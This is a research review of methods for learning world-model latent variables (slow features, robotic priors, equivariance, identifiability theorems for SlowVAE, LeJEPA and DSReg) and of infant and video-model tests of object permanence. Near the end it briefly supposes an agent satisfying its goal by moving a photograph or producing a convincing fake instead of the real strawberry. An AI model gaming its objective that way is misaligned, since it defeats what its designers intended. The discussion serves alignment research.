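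A photograph contains only indirect clues to depth. Burge, Fowlkes and Banks found in a large set of labelled natural images that the nearer object is more often on the convex side of a contour. It is also more often below a horizontal contour, as a hill is below the sky.

### Where the image and the object part company

A duck that swims behind a boat is still on the lake, even though it no longer appears in the image. More often, one object covers only part of another and breaks its outline into pieces. Wagemans points out that infinitely many shapes could be hidden in the gap, although people usually perceive only a few of them.

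The visible pieces still provide some evidence about the hidden part. Geisler and colleagues showed seven people two edge fragments on opposite sides of a grey disc and asked whether the fragments belonged to the same contour. They compared the answers with those of an ideal observer, a calculation that makes the best possible use of the measured statistics. With wider discs, both the people and the ideal observer identified fewer of the true matches. A world model therefore has to add permanence to the image, and the image provides less evidence as the gap grows.

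Turning the camera causes a different mismatch, as with the stationary box in Q Home's game. Suppose a strawberry lies in direction θ from the camera, and the camera points in direction φ. The strawberry's image then appears at horizontal position

u = c · tan(θ − φ),

where c depends on the lens. When the camera turns, φ changes, and so does u for every object in view. A model that stores a fixed θ for each object and a single changing φ can explain all this movement while keeping the objects still.

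*Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 2* (2025), by the independent alignment researcher Thane Ruthenis, discusses cases such as screens and newspapers, where the things that pixels depend on can change. When someone changes the television channel, the same patch of pixels stops depending on a football match and starts depending on a weather forecast. The text on a newspaper's front page depends on different events in each issue. A person can also see the same event directly, on video, or described in an article, and these look nothing alike. Methods for learning structure usually assume that the structure stays fixed while the data vary, and that assumption fails in these cases.

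Ruthenis's main example is a glider in Conway's Game of Life, a simulation in which the cells of a grid switch on and off by simple rules. A glider is a small pattern that travels diagonally across the grid. The cells themselves don't move, so the glider soon consists of entirely different cells, much like the box in Q Home's game that persists while its balls change places.

Of the basic regularities, closeness and smooth outlines are visible in the data and also hold for most physical objects. Continuous movement is visible only while the object stays in view and the camera stays fairly steady. Permanence, depth, and a fixed position in a room belong to a good explanation of the data rather than to the data themselves, as do the rules that determine which object a pixel depends on at a given moment.

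If the AI extracted its list of regularities from raw video, the list might include "things can vanish at any time", so Q Home has people supply the list instead. The designer also has to apply the list only to the model's objects, which should persist and move smoothly. The part of the model that turns objects into pixels must be free to produce sudden changes, because changing the channel changes every pixel on the screen.

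### Forbidding a jump or charging for it

Suppose a designer wants a latent variable z, which stands for a ball's position on a scale from 0 to 1, to move by less than 0.05 per frame. One option is to build the limit into the network's architecture. The model could compute each new position as

zₜ₊₁ = zₜ + 0.05 · tanh(h(zₜ, aₜ)),

where aₜ is the agent's action and h is any learned function. The function tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so z cannot jump, whatever the network learns. But if someone kicks the ball and it really moves 0.2 in one frame, the model needs more than four frames to catch up.

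A second option is to add a penalty during training, so that the network minimises

prediction error + λ · (zₜ₊₁ − zₜ)².

The number λ sets the weight of the penalty. Representing the kick correctly now adds a penalty of 0.04λ, and the network can do so if this reduces the prediction error by more than that amount. The drawback is that the network can also break the rule when the designer wants it to hold.

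The designer could instead restrict the language in which the AI states its hypotheses. If the language describes objects by a starting point and a velocity, an erratic path takes longer to describe than a smooth one, or can't be described at all.

### Slow features

The network can lower the penalty above just by shrinking z. If it divides z by 10 and multiplies it by 10 again before making predictions, the predictions stay the same but the penalty falls by a factor of 100. If the objective doesn't include prediction, the network can set z to a constant.

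*Slow feature analysis*, which Laurenz Wiskott and Terrence Sejnowski introduced in 2002, closes this loophole by fixing the scale. It looks for functions of the input whose outputs y₁, y₂ and so on change as slowly as possible. It minimises

⟨(dyⱼ/dt)²⟩

for each output, where the angle brackets mean an average over time, subject to these conditions:

- ⟨yⱼ⟩ = 0, which sets the average to zero;
- ⟨yⱼ²⟩ = 1, which fixes the scale and rules out constants;
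- ⟨yᵢyⱼ⟩ = 0 for different outputs, which stops the method from finding the same variable twice.

Suppose a strawberry swings from side to side once every 20 seconds while a lamp brightens and dims once a second, both following a sine wave. At the required scale, the strawberry's position scores about 0.1, the lamp's brightness about 39.5, and an equal mixture of the two about 19.8. Of the three, the method chooses the position first.

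If the strawberry and the lamp varied equally fast, the mixture would have the same slowness score as either of them, so a method could not use slowness to separate them. Guaranteeing that a method will recover the true variables therefore requires further conditions.

Slow feature analysis also differs slightly from Q Home's idea, because it looks for a cause that changes more slowly than the data rather than one that changes just like the data. This is useful because pixels often change quickly while the things causing them change slowly. For example, when a textured object drifts past, each pixel flickers. But the slowest cause may not be an object. If the webcam is near a window, daylight will change far more slowly than the strawberry.

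### Rules about actions

An agent that acts can use other regularities besides slowness. In 2015, the roboticists Rico Jonschkowski and Oliver Brock proposed a set of *robotic priors*, based on the idea that a robot's internal state should obey the same simple physics as the world. Their method learns a function that turns each camera image into a short list of numbers, the state s. Keeping the list short is one of the priors. The other four are penalties, in which Δsₜ is the change in state from one step to the next and E is an average over the robot's experience.

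**Temporal coherence** penalises large changes:

E[‖Δsₜ‖²]

**Proportionality** requires the same action to change the state by the same amount each time. *State Representation Learning for Control* (2018) gives it as

E[(‖Δsₜ₂‖ − ‖Δsₜ₁‖)² | aₜ₁ = aₜ₂],

where the condition after the bar selects pairs of moments at which the robot took the same action.

**Repeatability** also requires the change to have the same direction, if the robot starts from similar states:

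E[e^(−‖sₜ₂ − sₜ₁‖²) · ‖Δsₜ₂ − Δsₜ₁‖² | aₜ₁ = aₜ₂]

The first factor is 1 when the two states are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart, so distant states hardly count.

**Causality** pushes two states apart if the same action led to different rewards:

E[e^(−‖sₜ₂ − sₜ₁‖²) | aₜ₁ = aₜ₂, rₜ₁₊₁ ≠ rₜ₂₊₁]

Without the causality penalty, a network could satisfy the other three perfectly by giving every image the same state, since the state would then never change. *Unsupervised Representation Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that the causality penalty is meant to prevent this trivial solution. The penalty takes its highest value, 1, when all states are identical.

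Jonschkowski and Brock tested the method on a simulated robot in a square room with coloured walls. The robot received colour images of 16 by 16 pixels (768 numbers each) and took 5,000 random steps. It got a reward near one corner and a negative reward for touching a wall. From this data, the method learned to reduce each image to two numbers that matched the robot's position, except that the axes could be rotated or flipped. The method found an equivalent map when the camera hung above the room instead of sitting on the robot, even though the images were very different.

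The map also stayed the same when seven coloured shapes moved at random on the floor and walls. But this was a fairly easy test. The shapes differed from their background only in the image's red channel, so the network could filter them out by discarding that channel.

A test with two toy racing cars shows that what the method records depends heavily on the reward. The robot controlled the red car, and the green car had no effect on the reward. When limited to two numbers, the method recorded only the red car's position on the track. With five, it also recorded the green car's position, but more weakly. This is sensible for winning races, but it would be a problem for an AI whose reward omitted something people care about, because the method would treat that thing as a distraction.

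Researchers have since extended the priors. *Unsupervised state representation learning with robotic priors* (2017) used them to learn the 3D position of a robot's hand from larger, more realistic images, and reported both promising results and limitations. Real robots rarely repeat exactly the same action, so *Low Dimensional State Representation Learning with Robotics Priors in Continuous Action Spaces* (2021) compares all pairs of actions and gives more weight to similar ones. The 2022 review concludes that the priors work efficiently for simple robot tasks but generalise poorly.

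Jonschkowski also developed a version that divides the state into positions and velocities. It imposes this division as a hard constraint and uses penalties to encourage positions to vary and velocities to change slowly. A designer can therefore combine hard constraints and penalties in the same model.

### Slots for objects

Another way to build structure into a network is to divide its latent variables into *slots*, each meant to hold one object. A typical model with K slots produces an image as

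x̂ = m₁ ⊙ D(z₁) + … + m_K ⊙ D(z_K).

Here zₖ is the content of slot k, and D is a decoder, shared by all slots, that renders an image of one object. The mask mₖ gives the share of each pixel that comes from slot k, and the masks add up to 1 at every pixel. The symbol ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication.

This format suits occlusion well. When the duck swims behind the boat, its mask can drop to zero while its slot still stores its position and speed, so the model can predict where the duck will reappear. A model with a single undivided list of variables could do this too, but nobody would know which variables represented the duck.

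The formula does not force each slot to hold exactly one object. A network could put half the duck in one slot and the other half, along with some of the lake, in another. Slots make object permanence easy to represent, but the network could still lose its information about the duck as soon as the duck's mask reaches zero, unless the designer adds a rule to prevent this or keeping the information improves performance on the training videos.

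### Equivariance

Slots are interchangeable. If we swap the contents of two slots, the model should make the same predictions with those slots swapped. This is a case of *equivariance*, the most exact form of shared structure in common use. A function f is equivariant if

f(gx) = ρ(g)f(x)

for every transformation g in some chosen set, such as all shifts or all rotations. Hoffman and colleagues' theorem assumed the same condition for perception, except that here the matching change to the output, ρ(g), may take a different form from g.

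The familiar example is convolution, the main operation in many image-recognition networks, which applies the same small filter at every place in an image. Suppose the filter subtracts each pixel from the one to its right. A row of pixels 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0 gives 0, 1, 0, −1, 0, with a 1 where the bright patch starts and a −1 where it ends. If the patch moves one place to the right, the row becomes 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0 and the output becomes 0, 0, 1, 0, −1, which is the old output moved one place to the right. The network therefore doesn't have to learn to detect an edge separately at each position.

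Equivariance also answers part of Newman's objection, because the designer fixes ρ in advance. The model's variables must "rotate" with the object under ρ, rather than under a relation chosen afterwards to fit them.

Wang (2026), in *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group*, applied the idea to a whole world model. The model has an encoder E, which turns an observation x into latent variables z, and a predictor f, which uses z and an action a to predict the next latent variables. Both are equivariant:

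E(gx) = ρ(g)E(x) and f(ρ(g)z, ga) = ρ(g)f(z, a)

Wang also requires ρ(g) to preserve lengths, as a rotation does, so the model is equally accurate in every orientation. If we rotate a whole situation, the model's prediction and the correct answer both rotate by ρ(g). Their difference rotates too, so its length, which is the error, stays the same.

Wang trained models on a limited range of orientations and tested them on the rest. The equivariant model's error stayed the same, as the theorem requires. An ordinary network's error grew by a factor of 12.7 in a two-dimensional task and 17.2 in a three-dimensional one. On recordings of a real robot arm, an ordinary network 4.5 times larger got 11 times worse in unfamiliar orientations, while the equivariant one again did not change.

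The ordinary network can achieve lower ratios than these. When Wang also trained it on rotated copies of the data, its error grew by a factor of only 1.06 to 1.46. Equal error also isn't always low. In the three-dimensional task, the equivariant model's error was about 0.43, on a scale where predicting no change scores 1.

The world may lack the symmetry imposed on the model. A strawberry on a table, for example, can't turn freely in every direction because gravity pulls it down. Wang tested this mismatch by gradually breaking the symmetry of the simulated world. The equivariant model got worse but still beat the ordinary network when more than half of the symmetry was gone.

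Two limits are more serious for Q Home's purpose. The theorem holds for any setting of the network's weights, even before training, when the latent variables track nothing useful. Equivariance therefore constrains how a variable responds to a rotation but doesn't determine which object the variable describes. The equation also assumes that we can compute the rotated observation gx from x. We can do this easily for Wang's three-dimensional data, which list points in space, but we can't do it for a photograph of the front of a strawberry, because the photograph doesn't contain the back.

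Wang's training also included VICReg, a recent descendant of the conditions in slow feature analysis. VICReg is a set of penalties, used in many current world models, that keeps each latent variable from shrinking to a constant and discourages different variables from carrying the same information. Slow feature analysis enforces both conditions exactly, but VICReg only encourages them, which makes them practical for large networks.

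### A language for smooth movement

A restricted language constrains whole hypotheses rather than the numbers inside a network. Suppose an AI must describe a ball's position in 100 frames, and each number takes 10 bits. Listing every position takes 1,000 bits. If the language has an instruction meaning "start here and move at this velocity", a steady path takes two numbers, or 20 bits. A path with one sudden jump needs a second start and velocity, plus about 7 bits to specify the frame where the jump occurs, or about 47 bits in total. An AI that prefers short descriptions will therefore assume smooth movement unless the data contain good evidence against it.

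In 2014, Jonathan Scholz and colleagues restricted the language much further by allowing only hypotheses based on the laws of physics. The AI then had to learn a limited number of physical parameters instead of an arbitrary rule for how the world changes. People can easily read such a model. But someone must tell the AI in advance which numbers are the objects' positions and velocities, and finding those in sensory data is the difficult part of ontology identification.

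To close this gap, the language would also have to describe the different ways a thing can appear. Ruthenis proposes generalising the trick behind convolution. The AI would keep a library of familiar patterns and transform its data in different ways, such as shifting an image or reading a text as a report of an event, until the data matched one of those patterns. A commenter suggested that the AI could often work out the right transformation from the most noticeable features instead of searching for it. For example, to find a glider in an otherwise empty grid, it could start with the cells that have changed.

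Ruthenis acknowledges that this is impossible in general, because some transformation will turn almost anything into anything else, which is close to Newman's point about relations. Ruthenis proposes giving each transformation a probability, based on the assumption that the world is simple and on what the AI has already recognised in it. Ruthenis saw one obvious way to formalise this but wondered whether it could be avoided, and was offering bounties for help with questions such as what the alternatives are.

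## When do constraints provably recover the hidden variables?

A preference for slow variables cannot separate a strawberry from a lamp that varies at the same speed. Some other constraints can, and researchers have proved that they make the latent variables identifiable. Each proof relies on assumptions about the world, so its value for Q Home's proposal depends on whether real scenes meet those assumptions.

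Klindt, Schott and colleagues (2020) introduced SlowVAE, the method technically closest to the proposal, in *Towards Nonlinear Disentanglement in Natural Data with Temporal Sparse Coding*. They measured how objects change between frames of natural video, then built a model whose latent variables had to change in a similar way.

### Many small changes and a few jumps

Klindt and colleagues used videos from YouTube and from a self-driving car, with each object already outlined. They made more than 300,000 comparisons of an object's outline at two nearby moments, recording the change in its horizontal position, vertical position and area. Most changes were tiny but a few were large, a distribution statisticians call *sparse*. This regularity differs a little from Q Home's, which allows no jumps.

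SlowVAE is a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses images into latent variables and rebuilds the images from them. It assumes that each latent variable has a standard Gaussian distribution in the first frame, with mean 0 and variance 1. The variables then change independently, and the probability density of each change is proportional to

exp(−λ|zₜ − zₜ₋₁|^α).

The number λ sets the typical size of a change, and α sets the shape of the distribution. If α is 2, the changes are Gaussian. Smaller values give more tiny changes and more large jumps. A value of about 0.5 fit the videos best, but Klindt and colleagues used 1 because it simplified the calculations.

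Their theorem compares the true world with a learned model. Both must have the form above, with the same λ and the same α below 2. Both decoders must be *injective*, meaning that different latent values always give different images. If the world and the model then produce the same distribution of image pairs, their latent variables are identical except for order and sign. The model might list the strawberry's position second, or measure it from right to left, but it can't combine the position and the lamp's brightness in one variable.

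An example shows why α has to be below 2. Suppose the strawberry moves by 1 unit while the lamp stays steady, so the change is (1, 0). A model whose axes are turned by 45 degrees records this change as about (0.71, 0.71). With α = 2, the sum in the exponent is 1² + 0² = 1 for the original variables and 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 for the turned ones, so both descriptions are equally probable. With α = 1, the sums are 1 and 1.41, so the turned model assigns this common change a lower probability. If the turned model satisfied the constraint, it would generate videos in which the strawberry and the lamp usually changed together, which would not match the data.

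Klindt and colleagues tested the method on the outlines of pedestrians, using pairs of frames 0.15 seconds apart on average. They matched each true factor with a learned variable and measured the correlation between them. The correlations averaged about 80% for SlowVAE, and 68% and 59% for two rival methods. In one trained SlowVAE model, they were 95% for vertical position, 81% for horizontal position and 95% for size. With α = 2, the method did much worse, as the theorem predicts. But on simple drawn shapes that moved like objects in real videos, all three methods scored about 50%.

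Natural video violates some of the theorem's assumptions. When a pedestrian walks towards the camera, the outline's position and size change together, so they aren't independent. One object can also hide another, so different scenes may give the same image. The true factors in the test were also properties of the pedestrian's outline in the image rather than of the pedestrian. The result therefore supports using this regularity to find what varies in an image, but doesn't show whether the physical causes follow the same statistics.

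### A world of drifting Gaussian variables

SlowVAE has to rebuild every image, but a *joint-embedding predictive architecture* (JEPA) does not. It trains an encoder, a network that turns an image into a list of numbers, to give similar lists to related images such as nearby frames. LeJEPA, a version from 2025, also pushes the numbers towards independent standard Gaussian distributions, which stops the encoder from giving every image the same list. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) proves that this method recovers the latent variables of a certain kind of world.

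In that world, the latent variables are independent and Gaussian, and each one changes according to

z′ = rz + √(1 − r²)η.

z is the value at one moment, z′ is the value at the next, and η is fresh Gaussian noise with variance 1. The number r, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between the two moments. With r = 0.9, a strawberry 2 units to the right of centre will be, on average, 1.8 units to the right at the next moment, with a standard deviation of about 0.44. The square root keeps the variance at 1.

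With a single latent variable, the proof is short. The camera turns z into an image and the encoder turns the image into a number, which we can write as h(z). Training minimises the average of (h(z′) − h(z))², while keeping the mean of h(z) at 0 and its variance at 1. Expanding the square gives

E[(h(z′) − h(z))²] = 2 − 2E[h(z′)h(z)].

So training optimizes h to make its values at the two moments as strongly correlated as possible. Slow feature analysis has the same objective.

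We can write any such function as a sum of *Hermite polynomials*, much as we can write a sound as a sum of pure tones. The first three are z, z² − 1 and z³ − 3z. They are uncorrelated with each other when z is a standard Gaussian variable. If we know z, the expected value of the second polynomial at the next moment is

E[z′² − 1 | z] = r²z² + (1 − r²) − 1 = r²(z² − 1).

The polynomial keeps its form but shrinks by a factor of r². The same calculation for the third gives r³(z³ − 3z), and in general a component of degree k keeps a correlation of rᵏ. If w₁ is the share of h's variance that comes from degree 1, w₂ the share from degree 2, and so on, the total correlation is

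w₁r + w₂r² + w₃r³ + …

The shares add up to 1, and r is larger than any of its higher powers, so the score is highest when all of the variance comes from degree 1. This makes h(z) equal to z or −z. Any nonlinear encoding changes faster than this linear one and scores lower. With r = 0.9, the linear encoding scores 0.9, while an encoding with half of its variance from degree 1 and half from degree 3 scores (0.9 + 0.729)/2 = 0.8145.

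With several latent variables, the best encoder gives h(z) = Qz, where Q is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. This rules out the distance-dependent turn that scrambled the strawberry and the lamp. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero tested LeJEPA on the same kind of turn, with twice the angle, and the encoder undid it. In simulations with up to 2,048 latent variables, a linear function of the learned variables explained more than 99.9% of the variation in the true ones.

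But the learned variables may still be a fixed rotation of the true ones, so each may mix position and brightness. This doesn't matter for some goals. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero proved that a planner chooses the same actions in the rotated variables if rotation doesn't change its costs, as when the cost is the distance between the current state and a target state. An agent could therefore pursue the goal "make the scene match this one" without undoing the rotation. But the goal "put the strawberry at position 1, whatever the lamp does" concerns only position, so the designer would first have to find the combination of learned variables that gives position.

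### When the world isn't Gaussian

Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero also proved a converse. Among worlds with independent latent variables, random noise added at each step, and statistics that stay the same over time, only Gaussian worlds guarantee linear recovery. To prove this, they worked out which distributions make the slowest-changing function of a variable z a straight line. The slope of log p(z), where p is the probability density, must then be a linear function of z, so log p(z) is a downward parabola and p is Gaussian.

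In other worlds, the slowest function still always rises or always falls as the variable increases, but at an uneven rate. Suppose a strawberry wanders at random along a table 1 metre long and is equally likely to be anywhere. The slowest function of its position x is then cos(πx). Moving the strawberry 10 centimetres from the end of the table changes this function by 0.05, but moving it the same distance across the middle changes it by 0.31. A designer using this function could still tell left from right but would misjudge distances.

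The theorem also requires every variable to have the same correlation r from one moment to the next. Suppose the strawberry's position has a correlation of 0.99, while the lamp's brightness has a correlation of 0.9. The second Hermite polynomial of the position, which is a function of its square, then has a correlation of 0.99² ≈ 0.98, still higher than the lamp's. An encoder with two uncorrelated outputs can score better by storing the position and this polynomial and leaving out the lamp. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero saw this failure in their experiments. It is a serious problem for ordinary scenes, where daylight, furniture, people and flies change at very different speeds.

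Differences in how fast the hidden variables change can also help recover them. A method that Sprekeler and colleagues published in 2014 finds the slowest variable, removes every function of it from the data, then finds the next slowest. If all the speeds differ, this recovers each variable separately. According to Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, however, errors build up at each step, and the method has only worked for up to about six variables.

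They also tested LeJEPA on images of Reacher, a simulated robot arm whose two joint angles are the latent variables. They trained encoders on two sets of these images. For the first set, they drew the angles from the Gaussian process in the theorem. With r = 0.99, a linear function of the true angles explained 95% of the variation in the learned variables. The second set came from recordings of a trained controller moving the arm towards targets, and on this set a linear function of the true angles never explained more than 50%.

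The time between the two images in a pair also mattered. With consecutive frames from the controller, a linear function of the learned variables explained 71% of the variation in the shoulder's angle and essentially none in the wrist's. With frames eight steps apart, it explained about 80% for both angles. Consecutive frames are nearly identical, so they provide little training signal.

A further theorem helps to explain this. Let δ be the amount by which the training score misses its optimum, and let ε measure how far the learned variables are from being uncorrelated with variance 1. After the best rotation, the mean squared error, summed over all variables, is at most

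D + (ε + D)², where D = δ/(2r(1 − r)).

To keep D at 0.05, δ can be as large as 0.009 when r = 0.9, but only about 0.0001 when r = 0.999.

The controller's recordings broke several assumptions at once. The wrist spent most of its time near two positions, the two joints moved at different speeds, and the shoulder could turn full circle. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the worse recovery was due to the non-Gaussian distribution. But in a separate simulation that varied only the distribution's shape, recovery was best when the distribution was Gaussian.

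The arm and the camera were the same in both cases, so what the encoder learned depended on how the arm had moved. This matters for an AI that learns from its own experience, because an agent that is good at its task tends to visit only the states the task requires. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero suggest collecting data through exploration that resembles a random walk.

### Which pixels does each variable affect?

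Zheng, Klindt and colleagues (2026) try to remove the remaining rotation in *DSReg*. Their example is a household robot that should slide a cup to the left without moving a nearby knife. If one learned variable mixes the positions of the cup and the knife, a correction meant for the cup can also move the knife.

No statistic of Gaussian latent variables can detect a rotation, so DSReg instead compares rotations of the learned variables by which parts of the observation each variable affects (its *dependency footprint*). It selects the rotation with the fewest dependencies in total.

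Suppose an image has 100 pixels. The strawberry slides along a strip of 30 pixels, so its position affects only those 30, while the lamp's brightness affects all 100. That makes 130 dependencies. If the two learned variables each mix position and brightness, both affect all 100 pixels, which makes 200 dependencies. DSReg therefore selects the unmixed variables, because they have fewer dependencies.

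The proof starts from variables already correct up to a rotation, as LeJEPA's theorem provides. It also assumes that no two variables have the same footprint and that the effects of different variables on a pixel don't exactly cancel. DSReg then recovers each variable up to order and sign. SlowVAE leaves the same ambiguity, but DSReg doesn't need to reconstruct images or assume sparse changes.

Distinct footprints are hard to get in video because a footprint includes every pixel that the variable can affect in any state with a real chance of occurring. If the cup and the knife can each appear anywhere in the picture, both footprints cover the whole picture. The horizontal and vertical positions of a single freely moving object have the same problem. In these cases, instead of raw pixels, DSReg would need observations in which different variables affect different parts.

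### What changes when the agent acts?

The results so far concern a passive observer. In *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) extended LeJEPA's theorem to an agent whose actions affect the state:

zₜ₊₁ = Azₜ + Baₜ + noise.

The matrix A describes how the current state affects the next one, and B describes the effect of the action a. The states, actions and noise are Gaussian. A predictor receives the encoder's output and the action, and training minimises its error in predicting the encoder's next output.

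Under two conditions, this recovers the state and the effects of the actions, up to one shared rotation or reflection. One condition limits how much the variables can differ in predictability, much as LeJEPA's theorem requires similar speeds. For example, if the current state and action predict 90% of the variation in the most predictable variable, they must predict more than 0.9² = 81% of the variation in the least predictable one. In simulations, recovery got worse gradually around this limit, so the condition is probably stricter than necessary.

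The other condition is that actions vary even when the state is the same. Suppose the true rule is z′ = 0.5z + 0.4a + noise, and the agent always chooses a = z. Then z′ = 0.9z + noise throughout the data. A model in which the action has no effect fits as well as the true rule, and so does z′ = 0.1z + 0.8a + noise. But these models make different predictions when the agent chooses an action other than a = z.

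A little random variation in the actions solves the problem in principle, but a model with a small error on the agent's usual actions can still have a large error on other actions. If the variation has a standard deviation of σ, a model with an error of δ on the usual actions can have an error of δ/σ² on actions that vary by a standard deviation of 1. With σ = 0.1, that is 100 times larger. In experiments, Zhang and colleagues found that models trained without such variation predicted the results of the usual actions well but those of other actions badly. Planners that used these models missed their targets, and adding enough variation almost eliminated the misses.

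### Comparing labelled classes

People can also supply information as labels. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts*, by Zheng, Xie and Zhang (2025), considers images that people have sorted into classes. Images of sharks might depend on concepts such as "predator" and "sleek body", and images of turtles on "shell". Lighting affects both kinds of image but doesn't depend on the class.

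The theorem requires the classes to differ enough in the concepts they involve, and the class-dependent concepts to be independent of each other once the class is known. The learned model must also have no more links between classes and concepts than the true model. The function that turns concepts into images can be very complicated, but it must be smooth and invertible. The theorem does not require Gaussian variables or any particular rule of change over time.

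Zheng, Xie and Zhang proved that such a model recovers each class-dependent concept separately, up to order and an invertible change of scale. It recovers the remaining concepts only as a group, so lighting and water temperature, for example, could be mixed with each other but not with "shell". If only some classes differ enough, the model can still recover the concepts that distinguish those classes. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* also reports tests on real photographs, in which one learned variable corresponded to a panda's bear-like features and another to its black-and-white colouring.

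This result is the most flexible, but it can't make up for labels that don't distinguish the fruit from its pixels, as in Yudkowsky's example.

### The strawberry and its image

All five results assume in some form that the observation determines the latent state.

| Result | Remaining ambiguity | How the observation determines the state |
|---|---|---|
| SlowVAE | Order and sign | Different states always give different images |
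| LeJEPA | Rotation or reflection | Some encoder can work out the state from the image |
| DSReg | Order and sign | It starts from variables that an encoder has already recovered from the image |
| Controlled world models | Rotation or reflection | The function from states to observations is invertible |
| Latent concepts | Order and scale for class-dependent concepts; a mixture within the group for the rest | The function from concepts to images is invertible |

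Newer work often makes the same assumption, that the function from states to observations is invertible. Ye, Piya and colleagues (2026), for example, assume this in *Meta-iLaD*, where they aim to use a few example recordings to recover the state, the rule by which it changes, and the conditions that affect this rule.

Methods that encode one image at a time must assume that each image determines the value of every latent variable. If an encoder f recovers the state z up to a rotation Q, then f(x) = Qz for every image x. Inverting the rotation gives z = Q⁻¹f(x), which depends only on the image.

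This is a problem for Q Home's purpose. Suppose the webcam doesn't move and the strawberry slides along the table. We can then calculate the strawberry's position from the position of its image, and vice versa, so a learned variable that tracks one also tracks the other, perhaps on a different scale. The theorems in SlowVAE, LeJEPA and DSReg can't treat the two positions as separate latent variables, because they assume that latent variables are independent. They guarantee one variable for both positions and don't determine which position is the cause. An agent trying to bring this variable to a certain value might move a photograph of a strawberry instead of the strawberry itself.

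Adding photographs to the training data helps only if they are imperfect. If the edge of the photograph is visible, the image still determines what is in front of the camera, and a model could have a separate variable for the photograph. LeJEPA's theorem would not cover this variable, because a variable with only two values isn't Gaussian. If the photograph is perfect, two different states produce the same image, so the theorems don't apply. Yudkowsky's strawberry problem is about this second case, where the agent can make a convincing fake.

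The assumption also fails in more ordinary cases, such as when a duck swims behind a boat. Treating a short clip as the observation, instead of a single frame, helps if the duck keeps swimming steadily, but not if it turns around while hidden. Zhang and colleagues leave such partly hidden states to future work.

An agent can act to learn which variable is the cause, as in the test that distinguishes the real number of lives in a video game from the number on the display. Here, the agent could push the strawberry, which also moves its image, and then slide a photograph in front of the lens, which changes only the image.

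To learn from the photograph, though, the agent needs other evidence about the strawberry while the photograph covers the lens. It could remember the earlier frames and check them against what the camera shows afterwards, or feel for the strawberry with a touch sensor on its arm. The theorem on controlled world models does not cover the memory approach, because it assumes the current observation reveals the whole state after every action. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero suggest extending their own result by treating actions as interventions on the latent variables. For the webcam, such a theorem would also have to allow for moments when the strawberry is hidden or the image is fake.

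## Do people and trained models use such regularities?

Q Home claims that people build deep models of the world out of basic regularities, such as permanence and continuity. This is a claim about psychology, so experiments can test it. Researchers have run similar experiments on AI models. If a model already picks up these regularities from video, a designer would have less to impose on it.

Experiments can test three things about a regularity. It is *present* in a model if someone can read it from the model's internal state, for example by finding the position of a duck that is behind a boat. The model *uses* it if the model's predictions or actions depend on it. Imposing it on a model might also *help people locate concepts*, so that they find the duck more easily than in an unconstrained model. The case for a shared-structure constraint depends on whether it helps people in this way,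 but most experiments test only presence or use.

### Infants and hidden objects

Infants can't describe what they expect, so psychologists measure how long infants look at things. In the *violation-of-expectation* method, an infant watches two similar events, one of which is physically impossible. If infants look longer at the impossible one, psychologists take this as a sign of surprise.

In 1985, Renée Baillargeon, Elizabeth Spelke and Stanley Wasserman showed five-month-olds a screen that swung back and forth through 180 degrees, like a drawbridge. Once the infants had lost interest, the researchers placed a box behind the screen. The screen then either stopped when it reached the hidden box (the possible event) or swung all the way, through the space where the box should have been (the impossible event). The infants looked longer at the impossible event, even though they had already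 seen the full swing many times.

In 1992, Spelke and other colleagues tested infants' expectations of continuity and solidity using a ball that fell behind a screen. Infants looked longer if the ball appeared under a shelf that should have stopped it. They did not show similar expectations about gravity or inertia. This fits Q Home's account fairly well, since the infants applied continuity to a ball they could not see.

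Critics have offered simpler explanations for the looking times. In 1999, Susan Rivera and colleagues argued that infants in the drawbridge experiment might look longer at the impossible swing just because it is longer and they prefer to watch more movement. Showing infants the full swing beforehand reduces this problem but may not remove it. Total looking time can also miss reactions that show up in which part of the scene infants look at or when their pupils change, according to studies cited in *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (Xu and Cai, 2026).

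Psychologists also disagree about where these expectations come from. Many attribute them to "core knowledge", a set of innate or early-developing systems for representing things such as objects and numbers. Others think infants could learn them quickly from what they see. Neither view establishes the later part of Q Home's account, in which people use the same regularities in deeper theories, and the infant experiments don't test it.

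### Learning rigidity from ten pictures

In *Modeling infant object perception as program induction*, Fränken, Lucas and colleagues built a general learner to test whether it could acquire such regularities without a special system for objects. The learner receives a video of ten images. A neural network first replaces each image with a grid of codes, perhaps one code for a small block, another for a large block and a third for the background. Each code then gives a *mask*, a grid with a 1 wherever that code appears and a 0 elsewhere.

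The learner next searches for short programs that predict how the masks change. It builds them from a small set of instructions, including arithmetic, overlap and shifting a mask sideways or vertically. Bayes' rule balances how simple a program is against how well it fits:

P(program | data) ∝ P(program) · P(data | program)

The instruction "move x 1", for example, predicts that a block will shift one cell sideways in each frame. When the programs don't explain something, the learner looks for more structure or fills in missing data.

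Fränken and colleagues tested it in eight small worlds inspired by infant experiments. Two concerned persistence, three rigidity, and one whether an object stays the same while hidden. The learner found programs that captured rigidity and persistence. It could also describe a melting block by shifting a copy of it vertically and keeping only the cells where the copy and the original overlap, so the method does not force every object to be rigid.

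The list of instructions still gives the learner a head start. "Move" shifts every cell of a mask by the same amount, so rigid movement takes one short instruction, but a block whose parts scatter would need a much longer program. The result shows that a learner *could* acquire these regularities from a general vocabulary and very little data, but it doesn't show that infants do. The programs resemble the small models in Q Home's account of people, but they describe patches in an image, and the learner doesn't build a deeper theory from them.

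### Surprise in video models

AI researchers have adapted the violation-of-expectation method to neural networks. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, applied it to V-JEPA, Meta's video version of the joint-embedding architecture that LeJEPA also uses. In V-JEPA, an encoder turns video into a representation, and a predictor fills in the representation of a hidden part of the video. Training encourages the encoder to keep what is predictable and discard details such as the exact flicker of each pixel, but doesn't explicitly specify that the world contains objects.

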